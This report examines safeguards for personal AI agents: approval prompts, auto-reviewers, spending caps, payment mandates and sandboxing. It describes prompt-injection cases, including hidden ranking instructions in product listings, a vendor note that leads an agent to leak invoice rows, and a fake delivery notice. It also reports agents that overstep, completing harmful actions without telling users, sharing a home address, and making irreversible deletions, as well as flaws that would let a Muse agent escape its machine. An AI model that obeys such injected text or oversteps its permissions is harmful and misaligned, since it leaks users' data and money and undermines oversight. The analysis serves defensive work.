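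The companies differ more in how they enforce these limits. xAI tells users to write them into the request, as in "Do not change the campaign or message the agency". This is an instruction to the model, like the one Summer Yue's agent lost. ChatGPT's app settings range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk and leaves out of the standard account-wide menu. Between them is "Allow low-risk actions", which automatically approves actions OpenAI classifies as minor, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be denied.

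Claude in Chrome lets users manage financial accounts, although Anthropic strongly advises against it. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the extension blocks adult sites and known piracy sites but only asks permission before it opens a financial site. By default, the side panel approves actions automatically, while Claude screens its own actions and pauses when it judges that something needs the user. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear how independent that screening is of the model it is supposed to check.

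The table leaves out some tasks because their harm would fall mostly on other people or come from the request itself. OpenAI's 2025 agent also refused tasks of this kind. It refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy. In ten manual tests, it refused every request to make important decisions about housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive personal data. With so few tests, an agent that failed a quarter of the time could still pass all ten about once in 18 tries.

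IMDA and some of the experts are much stricter, because they object to what an agent can read as well as what it can do. In May 2026, IMDA advised individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions or handling sensitive personal data. Taken literally, this rules out every task in the table that involves email or money, which leaves little beyond price comparison and harmless documents. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, takes a similar view of the commercial products. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), he says he would love the help but doesn't trust agents like Muse and dots with his email, banking details or health records. He fears that attackers could exploit the agents or that the agents could exceed his instructions.

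Part of IMDA's case applies only to OpenClaw. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to the program, over 100 of them rated high and over ten critical. An attacker can use some of those flaws without fooling the model, and a company's own hardened service may not have them. IMDA also accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, and asks that people take on the risk deliberately rather than by leaving the default settings unchanged.

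Kovetz's refusal makes sense for an agent with full access, but it seems too strict for one that can read the mail and cannot act on it or send it anywhere. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fast Company Middle East that agents could damage a reputation, leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts". Each of those harms requires different access, and a user can withhold the bank login and still get help with everything else. The experts were judging whole products and gave no failure rates, so their warnings are better evidence that specialists are worried than of which tasks are dangerous.

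### What people actually delegate

*Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the agent Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but adds that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" AI assistants. *The AI Industry Has a Major Problem* (Tangermann, 2026) argues that ordinary people don't seem very interested in what agents like Muse offer. Both can be right, since downloading a free app takes much less commitment than connecting a bank account to it.

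A survey of 4,000 Americans by the data company JD Power suggests strong demand for financial advice from AI. In the previous three months, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). More than a third of those users said it had helped them make smarter financial decisions, about the same share as found their bank's advice helpful. The 40% figure doesn't show how many people let AI move their money, since someone can ask a chatbot how much to save each month without letting it make the transfer.

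Shoppers also say they want agents to work in ways close to the safer end of the table. In a Salesforce survey that AARP cites, shoppers wanted to approve purchases before an agent went ahead, and they wanted strong privacy protection and an easy way to switch the agent off. Younger people were much more interested than older people in product recommendations from agents, which an agent can make without access to a payment card.

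The same task can involve different amounts of personal data. A person can ask for a monthly budget by typing in only their income and rent. If they instead connect their accounts through ChatGPT's Finances feature, the budget will probably be better, but ChatGPT will also have access to details such as what they spend at the pharmacy.

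## Asking the user before acting

For nearly half of the common tasks sorted above, a person's approval was the smallest guardrail that made the task acceptable. Approval is easy to add to a product because the agent keeps all of its access. But it protects the user only if the request appears before the harmful action, the request shows what matters, and the person reads it.

### How a request works

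In the birthday errand, the model reaches the payment page and produces a tool call to place the order. If the product enforces approval, software outside the model checks the call against a list of actions that need the user's consent. Payments are on the list, so the software holds the call, shows the user a request, and runs the call only if the user approves.

The summary in that request can come from the agent, from a template that the software fills in, or from a second model. The source matters when the agent is wrong. An agent that has unknowingly picked up the sister's old address may describe the order as "a present sent to your sister's home". A template that prints the street address gives the user a chance to notice the mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its summaries from a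 separate record of the agent's actual calls, never from the agent's own account. It also ties each approval to the exact details shown, so if postage raises the total after the user has approved, the system has to check again.

Many products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of prompts that read "Allow this action?" with no context. Other products show the raw command, which may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

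If the user refuses, the software discards the call and tells the model, which can then try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the user thought the present was too expensive, but less welcome if the user didn't want a shop to have the sister's address, because the agent may give it to another shop. It therefore helps to give a reason for refusing, if the product allows it.

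If the user doesn't answer, the safest rule is for the agent not to act. The drawback is that a cheap fare may sell out before the user reads the request.

### Training a model to ask

A product can also rely on the model to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions, about the same as the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI calls the figure an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were mistakes in the scoring. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

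These figures are for an old model and come from tests of the model's own mistakes. OpenAI reported its prompt injection tests separately, so the figures don't show how often a hijacked agent would have asked the user before acting.

Many errors still get through when an agent asks the user about most of its actions. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, the agent asks about 91% of them, and the user catches half of the wrong ones they see. The user then stops 0.02 × 0.91 × 0.5, or 0.91%, of all actions, and about 1.1% still go through wrongly. The user saw and approved most of these errors (0.91% of all actions), and the agent never asked about the rest (0.18%). Asking every time would lower the total only to 1.0%, while a user who caught 80% of the errors they saw would lower it to about 0.5%.

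ChatGPT agent had a second protection called watch mode. It turned on when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the job. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode could detect whether the user was present but not whether they were paying attention. It also made the agent much less useful, since a user who has to watch every click saves little time.

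Newer research gives another reason not to rely on the model to ask. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where one page contained a fact that made the requested action harmful. When that page was on the agent's route, agents using a DeepSeek model always received it before deciding, but still completed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that went ahead almost never told the user about the problem. If a model doesn't stop because of such a fact, it is unlikely to ask the user about it.

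### Software that forces the question

Axios reports that Meta's Muse can propose an action, but separate software called Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. Sentinel sends the request directly to the user, bypassing the model. If the question and answer passed through the model, a hostile web page that had taken control of it could make it show the user a misleading question or return an approval the user never gave.

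According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says that every Muse purchase needs its own approval, even at a shop the user has already connected and with a saved payment method. This kind of safeguard works only as well as the software identifies which actions need approval, because the user never sees a request for an action it wrongly lets through. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes an incident in which Muse gave someone on Facebook Marketplace a user's home address without permission and invited them there. TechSpot gives no cause, but the approval system evidently did not prevent it.

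When one of OpenAI's dots does research that nobody asked for, it can use only read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows from the research goes through a separate check, and a purchase needs the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed an invoice that an early tester had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. The user must still take over to move money or change a password.

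Users can add to these rules. OpenAI's September 2026 account of the safeguards introduced Custom Rules alongside the separate check that runs before a dot acts. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK* (2026), which calls the feature Custom Instructions, gives the example of a rule that lets a dot draft emails but requires it to check with the user before sending them. Such a rule is much stronger if the separate check enforces it than if the model only reads it as text, as with Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

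### Whether people read the requests

Anthropic's data show that users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports this figure and quotes Anthropic's description of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because an approval rate shows carelessness only if we know how many of the requests were bad. If 98% of the requests were sound, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, can't get tired, yet it approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of the company's internal use.

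Hossain and colleagues wrote the requests themselves, so they knew which ones broke a restriction the user had set. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a restriction. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of request.

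| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

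When shown an ordinary short request, people approved more than half of the harmful actions. Showing them more information reduced that share substantially. It is less certain that summarising the consequence helps more than showing the log. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect of the summary compared with the log ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more.

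Real users may do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, whereas someone who has approved 200 sensible requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. But real users might also do better, because they know more about their own affairs than the volunteers knew about somebody else's invoices. The 55% is best read as evidence that a short request often fails even when people expect some requests to be harmful.

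Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from approving actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

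Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, a request didn't make the action's effect clear; some reports fell into both groups. Without automatic approval, users often faced hundreds of requests in a session. Reports of damage leave out the cases where a user read a request and prevented the damage, so they can't show how often approval requests work.

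### Attempts to fix reflexive approval

The most direct remedy is to ask less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and previously had to ask the user before doing anything outside it. Now a second AI agent reviews those actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

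In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which Codex overstepped on its own, such as irreversible deletions or unintended data transfers. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data, though this fell to 90.2% when the tests included deleting and tampering with data. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were actions that weren't serious enough to block. Its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee. These results can't be compared directly with those from the test with volunteers, because the tests were too different. But for hundreds of requests a day, the reviewer is probably safer than a person because it doesn't tire.

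Personal agents would benefit less from this arrangement. Most of a coding agent's work can stay in a sandbox, whereas an agent buying a present has to order it from a real shop and have it sent to a real address. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that when Codex operates other programs on the user's screen, requests for access to those programs still go directly to the user instead of the reviewer.

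Standing permissions, like those that let Muse do some low-risk tasks without asking, also reduce the number of requests. Muse's users can limit each permission to a single task, service, transaction or period. But people can grant more than they mean to. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Similarly, a user who always allows a personal agent to reply to a colleague, with only lunch plans in mind, would also be allowing replies that mention the user's salary.

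Some designers want agents to learn what they are allowed to do from a user's past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from such approvals would mistake them for the user's preferences.

Clearer summaries helped in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but they take time to read. At 20 requests a day, a user would spend about 11 minutes on the version with the summary and five on the short one. Summaries can also omit violations, because the monitoring software behind them detected only 89.2% in a separate test and would have missed about one in nine. When the researchers let the same software block actions by itself, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can detect that an action breaks the user's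 rule, blocking the action may be better than asking about it.

Delays and batch review have less evidence behind them. A mail program could hold each message for ten minutes and send it unless the user objects. An attentive user could cancel in time, but silence would count as consent, so this suits only messages that could do little harm. An agent could instead collect a day's requests into one list. This would interrupt the user once rather than 20 times, but the user might approve the whole list with one press.

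The user can also approve a plan before the work starts, as the coding agent Devin allows. If the user approves the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, an attacker has had no chance to influence it. But the plan can't show what the agent has yet to find out. A user could approve "send the present to my sister's address", and the agent could then take an old address from an email.

### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

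Critics argue that approval requests protect companies more than users. *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, complains that investigations after an incident record that "the user approved the action" and stop there. On this view, companies create more requests than anyone could read and then blame users for not reading them.

Meta's executives told Axios that Muse asks only about more sensitive actions because asking about every small one can lead people to approve reflexively, which can undermine safety. OpenAI similarly defends its automatic reviewer by arguing that frequent requests drive users to switch protections off altogether. Neither company proposes to stop asking about purchases, and approval from someone who understands the request is still the best evidence of what that person wants.

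The experiment with volunteers partly supports both sides. Even the short request led people to stop 45% of the harmful actions, all of which would have gone ahead without it, so asking for approval does more than shift blame. But the share of harmful actions people approved fell by more than half when the request was better designed, and the company, not the user, designs the request. A user who approves a clear request for the wrong item has made a mistake, and is much easier to blame than one who approved "Allow this action?" for the 40th time that day.

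### Where approval is enough

Approval works best when requests are rare and the user can tell from the screen whether the action is right. It works well for meeting invitations, short emails that the user reads in full, and purchases where the request shows the item, the total and the delivery address. A non-refundable booking is acceptable if the user checks the dates against their own calendar and the names against their passport, because the agent may have copied either from the wrong place.

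Asking the user before acting works badly when the user can't judge the action from the request. Someone approving a tax return just before it is submitted can see that the form is ready, but not whether the agent used last year's income. Similarly, someone approving a bank transfer can't tell whether an account number taken from an emailed invoice is correct.

Asking for approval also works poorly for large numbers of small actions. A user asked to approve 300 email deletions one at a time is unlikely to check each one carefully, and a single request to "clean up 300 emails" doesn't show whether any of them are important. The agent could instead move the emails to a folder where the user can still find them.

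Approval offers the least protection against leaks through the web addresses an agent opens while reading, because many products let agents open pages without the user's consent. A product could require approval for every page, but an agent comparing kettles might open 40 pages, and by the tenth the user would probably have stopped reading the addresses.

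## Limiting what the agent can spend

A spending limit protects the user even when they approve a purchase carelessly, because the card issuer enforces it. The main payment products for personal agents still rely mostly on approvals and on hiding the card number, which protect against different losses than a spending limit does.

### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a dot has put the $45 set of pottery tools in the basket, and postage brings the total to $53. The user, who had to add a card to ChatGPT Wallet only once, checks the order and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

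Neither the dot nor the shop ever has the real card number, so a thief who breaks into the shop's database can't steal it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

The fingerprint scan protects against hostile web pages, which may get an agent to press "buy" but can't supply the user's fingerprint. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. In early December, OpenAI began extending the wallet to US Plus subscribers with American Express cards. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that these subscribers must also confirm each purchase.

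The token and the scan don't prevent an approved purchase of the wrong thing. If a planted review leads the dot to a shop that never delivers, and the user approves the order, the payment goes through normally. American Express runs risk checks that might stop a payment to a known fake shop, but those checks can't detect that the sister already owns the same tools.

### The one-time card that Muse uses

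Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, as do many smaller agents. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, puts the number at about 200 in October 2026, up from about 70 in September. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process for developers. The agent creates a spend request with an amount, a seller and a description of the purchase. The request expires if the customer doesn't approve it within 30 minutes. Once they approve, Link gives the agent a card number for that purchase, which in Stripe's example stays valid for 12 hours.

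The card number works only once, so a thief who copies it after the purchase can't use it, and a free trial can't renew on the same card. If the shop tries to charge more than the approved amount, the agent has to ask for approval again. In the birthday errand, an agent with approval to spend $54 on the glazing kit would have needed a new approval when the $8 postage appeared. Stripe allows for this second request because some checkouts don't show shipping or tax until the buyer has entered card details.

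At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse can pay with the user's saved payment method instead of a one-time card, still without seeing the card details, according to Stripe.

Link's approval process is vulnerable to a hijacked agent because the agent writes the description that the customer reads before approving. For a one-time card, the agent also supplies the seller's name and web address, whereas Link identifies the seller itself when it issues its other kinds of payment token. A hijacked agent could describe an order from a fake shop as "pottery tools for your sister's birthday". Hill says in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Link can restrict a card or token by amount, currency and merchant. A merchant restriction could stop an agent from naming one shop and paying another, but the fake shop could still collect the money under its own name.

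Where the user approves spending also matters. Developers can connect Link to OpenClaw, and Link customers approve requests on Link's website or in its app. If OpenClaw controls a browser that is signed in to its owner's Link account, it might be able to approve its own request, unless Link asks for proof of identity again. The owner can prevent this by approving requests on a phone and keeping the agent's browser signed out of Link.

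SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, health and smart-home apps among Muse's connections, and hiding the card number also does not protect them.

### How much each limit can save

The value of a spending limit is clearest in the worst case. Suppose an attacker fully controls an agent for 30 days, until the user reads the card statement. The agent can pay only with that card, which has a $6,000 credit limit.

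| Limit on the agent's card | Most the user could lose in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Only the $6,000 credit limit | $6,000 |
| $60 per purchase | $6,000, in 100 purchases |
| $60 per day | $1,800 |
| $60 per day, and the card expires after seven days | $420 |
| $240 in any 30 days | $240 |
| $100 prepaid balance, with no automatic top-up | $100 |
| One-time card for $60 | $60 |

A limit on each purchase isn't enough by itself, because the agent can make many purchases, as with the repeated coffee orders. With a daily limit of d dollars, the loss can reach d × t if t days pass before the card expires or its owner blocks it. An expiry date is useful because the owner may be slow to notice. A prepaid balance limits the total loss however long the spending continues, provided that it doesn't refill automatically from the user's bank account.

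If a $240 limit resets on the first of each month, an attacker can spend $240 on 31 January and another $240 the next day. A limit on spending in any 30-day period prevents this. Stripe's Link tracks limits per transaction, per day and over 30 days, though its documentation allows any of them to be unlimited.

A merchant list, which restricts a card to named shops, makes the money harder to steal, though it doesn't lower the figures in the table. An attacker who controls an agent with a supermarket-only card can't pay themselves. They could still order goods to their own address or buy gift cards and resell the codes, so the list works best with a fixed delivery address and a block on gift cards. It works poorly if it includes an online marketplace where anyone can sell, because the attacker can open a shop there.

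All of these limits fail if the agent is signed in to an account where it can raise them, or if it can pay with another card saved at a shop.

Caps also make attacks less profitable. If the mass email in the earlier example hijacks 200 agents that each hold a $60 card, the attacker can steal at most $12,000, compared with $1 million if each agent can spend $5,000. A fraudster has much less reason to work for weeks on an email for the smaller sum, so widespread caps would probably reduce the number of attacks as well as the damage from each.

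A tight cap blocks some legitimate purchases. A household whose usual grocery order is $45 could set the limit at $50, but the order would fail whenever the total rose by more than $5. A $60 limit would block fewer orders, and an attacker could take at most $10 more per order. That seems worth it for groceries. For large purchases that vary in price, such as flights, a cap high enough to be useful also exposes the user to a large loss.

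### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A card limit restricts how much an agent spends, and often where, but usually not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to tie a payment to the user's wishes through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Only someone with the right secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the record.

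*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes three mandates. The Intent Mandate states what the user wants to buy and when. The Cart Mandate lists the chosen item, its price and the shipping, and the Payment Mandate authorises payment to the merchant. When the user is present, they approve and sign at each stage, and the merchant checks all three mandates before the payment goes through. If a dishonest shop raised the price from $53 to $73 after the user signed the cart, the signature would no longer match.

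For purchases made while the user is away and can't sign the cart, Google's original 2025 design has the user sign a more detailed Intent Mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then complete any purchase that meets those conditions. For example, a user might sign a mandate for "outdoor basketball shoes, under $120, by Friday." The mandate's wording matters much more in this case, because the user won't see the shoes before the agent pays.

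*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent payments, describes AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026.

### Misleading the agent before anyone signs

A signature proves that nobody changed a mandate after the user signed it, but not that the agent chose well beforehand. To test this gap, Debi and colleagues built a working AP2 shop from four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, one each to help the shopper, act for the merchant, process payments, and look after the shopper's card and address details. They followed the version of AP2 in which the user is present. In every trial, the shopper asked for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

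The researchers ran ten trials with ordinary product listings, and the agent ranked suitable shoes first. They then acted as a dishonest merchant and hid an instruction similar to "always rank this product first" in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request, for example by ignoring a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the ranking was less obviously wrong.

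In another ten trials, the attacker was a customer who asked the system for other customers' stored details. The system exposed another customer's data in two trials and attempted part of the access in three more. This happened because a language model was deciding whose records to open, and had little to do with mandates. In one failure, the model accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else without checking it. Ordinary software that looks up only the signed-in customer's records would prevent this, and Debi and colleagues also recommend moving such checks outside the model.

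The study is small, and ten successes in ten trials would happen about 10% of the time even if the true success rate were only 80%. The attacks were simple and the model is now old, so newer models might well resist the same text. The study also measured which product ranked first, not whether anyone bought it. A user who is present would still see the cart before signing and might notice the wrong brand.

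Even so, the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates. An agent that is misled before the user signs can prepare a technically valid mandate for something the user didn't want. If the user signs without looking closely, as people often do with approval requests, AP2 will protect the unwanted order from tampering.

The danger is probably greater when the user is away. A merchant who hides instructions in a listing could price bad shoes at $119, just under the sleeping shopper's $120 limit, and the purchase would meet every written condition. If the mandate allowed only one purchase, the shopper would still lose at most $120. A narrower mandate that named an exact model, size and shop would give the merchant almost no way to influence the agent's choice, but it would also leave the agent little to do besides wait for the price to fall.

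### How shops and card networks recognise agents

A shop that receives an automated order needs to know whether it comes from a customer's agent or from a bot testing stolen cards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, are meant to tell the two apart. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's programme, Agentic Commerce Experiences. OpenAI asks shops to support Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots, so that their firewalls can let its agents in.

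These schemes can help keep out impostors, but a genuine agent that has been hijacked would still sign its requests correctly while buying whatever the attacker wanted. Recognizing agents is therefore most useful alongside a spending limit, because a card issuer that knows an agent is paying could apply stricter rules than it would to the cardholder.

Many purchases fail before a spending limit matters. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases by agents, and some companies deliberately block agents. Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately after Muse launched, and Steele reports that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November. A shopper who usually buys from Amazon may therefore have to send the agent to a less familiar shop, where problems with an order are harder to spot.

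### Paying in stablecoins

Agents can also pay without a card by using x402, a system for payments in stablecoins. Stablecoins are digital tokens that aim to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. As *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) explains, an agent asks a server for something, such as a data feed, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again. A payment service called a facilitator moves the stablecoins, and the server then delivers the data. No person has to approve the payment, so x402 is practical for payments of a few cents, which nobody would want to review.

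Mistaken stablecoin payments are harder to reverse than mistaken card payments. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the issuer can take the money back from the merchant. Once a stablecoin transfer has settled, the payer usually depends on the recipient to return the money. Mao and colleagues list irreversibility among the features of financial systems that general AI security research tends to overlook.

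Small payments can also add up quickly. Stantchev describes a malicious server that keeps redirecting an agent so that it pays repeatedly. At one two-cent payment per second, this would cost $1,728 a day. A limit of $1 per payment would never stop it, but a limit of $5 per day would stop it after 250 payments, or about four minutes. Cloudflare announced wallets for x402 in August 2026, but their spending controls apply to single payments and not to sequences of them, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). Stantchev's own software also limits spending over any 24 hours and with each seller.

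The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, has a pay-as-you-go option in which the user first sets money aside in escrow. If the agent can't add to that deposit, a runaway loop can cost no more than the user put in. Mao and colleagues considered this protocol the most mature of those they surveyed.

x402 also creates a privacy problem. Each payment carries the web address of whatever the agent is buying, a description and a reason. The seller and the facilitator receive all three in readable form before any money moves, and cancelling the payment wouldn't recall them. An agent that pays three cents for a medical article could disclose its user's email address if the link contains it. Stantchev built a filter to remove personal details before they are sent and tested it on 2,000 invented payment requests. About 97% of what it flagged was personal data, but its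 overall score implies that it missed about one detail in six. It is safer to keep personal details from the agent while it makes these payments.

### Purchases that no longer need approval

A spending cap makes approval unnecessary only when the user could lose nothing worse than the purchase price. This is true of the small repeat purchases discussed earlier, such as a weekly order of named groceries delivered to the user's own address and paid for with a card limited to $240 in any 30 days.

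At present the big consumer wallets don't allow even this, though Hill says purchases without approval are planned for Link, and OpenAI has a similar plan for its wallet. Someone who wants unapproved purchases today can run their own agent and give it a prepaid or virtual card, as Jozefiak did with $25. Mao and colleagues call the sensible arrangement "supervised" autonomy: within strict limits, the agent carries out types of transaction the user has approved in advance, and a person handles the exceptions. For groceries, an exception might be a substitute product, a new shop or an order above the usual total.

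Letting an agent buy something new from an unfamiliar shop can also be reasonable under a small cap, if the user accepts that the whole amount might be lost to a bad product or fraud. A $15 phone case is an acceptable risk. A $60 birthday present for a sister is less clear, because capping the loss doesn't help if the present doesn't arrive in time, and the unfamiliar seller also gets her address.

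A spending cap is not enough when a mistake could do more harm than losing the money. An agent could order the wrong dose of a medicine for $8. It could book a $90 train ticket for the wrong day, and the user might miss a job interview. A person should check the details of purchases like these before the agent pays.

A contract can cost more than the agent's spending limit even when the first payment is within it. A first payment of $30 on a phone plan is within a $60 limit, but the plan costs $720 over 24 months. A one-time card would block the later charges without cancelling the contract, and the company could still ask for the money. A hotel booking that charges for a no-show, or a rental car whose driver is liable for damage, can also leave the user owing more later. The agent should get the user's approval before agreeing to anything that could create a debt beyond the first payment,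 however small that payment is.

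## Limiting what the agent can see and send

A $60 card limit caps the money an agent can lose at $60, but personal data has no similar cap. One short message can contain a password or a diagnosis, and a refund can't undo a leak. Often the data can't be hidden from the agent either. A shop can accept a payment token instead of a card number because it only needs the payment to go through, but a courier needs the recipient's real address.

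That leaves limiting how much the agent can read and where it can send what it has read. Anthropic's engineers call this containment, and they use sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic. They have put most of their effort into these boundaries, and report that many of their most surprising security failures happened there.

### How Muse keeps the agent away from passwords

Meta's engineers designed Muse assuming that an attacker may already control the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes several layers meant to limit the damage.

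The outermost layer is a separate virtual machine for each user, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others but should have no way to reach them. Inside it, the agent works in a smaller sealed area, which Meta calls the runtime cell, that also holds its tools and working files. Sentinel, the software that decides which of Muse's outgoing actions to allow, is outside the cell, along with the stored logins and the record of past actions. A command that Muse runs can have full administrator rights within the cell but almost none beyond it, so a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to rewrite the software that checks it.

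The browser runs on another virtual machine. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that the agent operates the browser through an intermediary and can't run arbitrary code on a web page. Rohan Adwankar, a Muse user, examined his own set-up and found the sealed container and the separate browser machine. His findings give Meta's account some independent support, though they cover only one user's set-up.

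Passwords stay outside the cell too. When Muse signs in somewhere, it uses a stand-in that Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, calls a surrogate token, so the real password never enters the agent's text. Microsoft does something similar with an agent that manages cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, the software adds the login details to each tool call and discards them afterwards, so the sandbox never stores them. The conversation history does keep a summary of each call's results, so an attacker who got into it would find no passwords but might still find much of the data they protect.

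Muse's layers should work together against an attack like the fake delivery notice, which tells the agent to put the balance from a bank statement into a web address. If Muse follows the instruction, it can find the statement, because the user has allowed it to read the mail. But it can't learn the mailbox password, and it can't email the statement to anyone if the user withheld permission to send. It could still try to open the web address, but Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel looks for an existing rule that authorises the request. If it finds none, it asks the user, who would see a request to open a strange website while Muse was summarising email.

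This covers the gap that ordinary approval requests leave for web addresses, but only if Sentinel's rules are narrow. A rule that let Muse open any website would also let it leak the balance.

### What Muse's design leaves open

A harmful message is harder for Sentinel to catch when the destination is allowed but the content is wrong. If a user lets Muse answer members of a football club without asking, a rule about recipients won't stop a reply that mentions one member's illness to another. Stopping it requires judging the text. Meta describes Sentinel as an agent itself, which suggests that it relies partly on a model's judgement, and a separate set of models also inspects what goes into and comes out of Muse's main model. Such models can miss things, as the photos exposed during Muse's testing suggest, and Meta still offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects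 a single user.

The boundary around each virtual machine can also fail. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the September release, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let a Muse agent escape its machine. At least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal Meta databases, according to a Meta source and internal documents. Several were in the underlying Linux software, which other companies also use. Meta fixed the flaws before launch, and its teams also reduced the number of network destinations the agents' machines could reach, to limit what an escaped agent could find.

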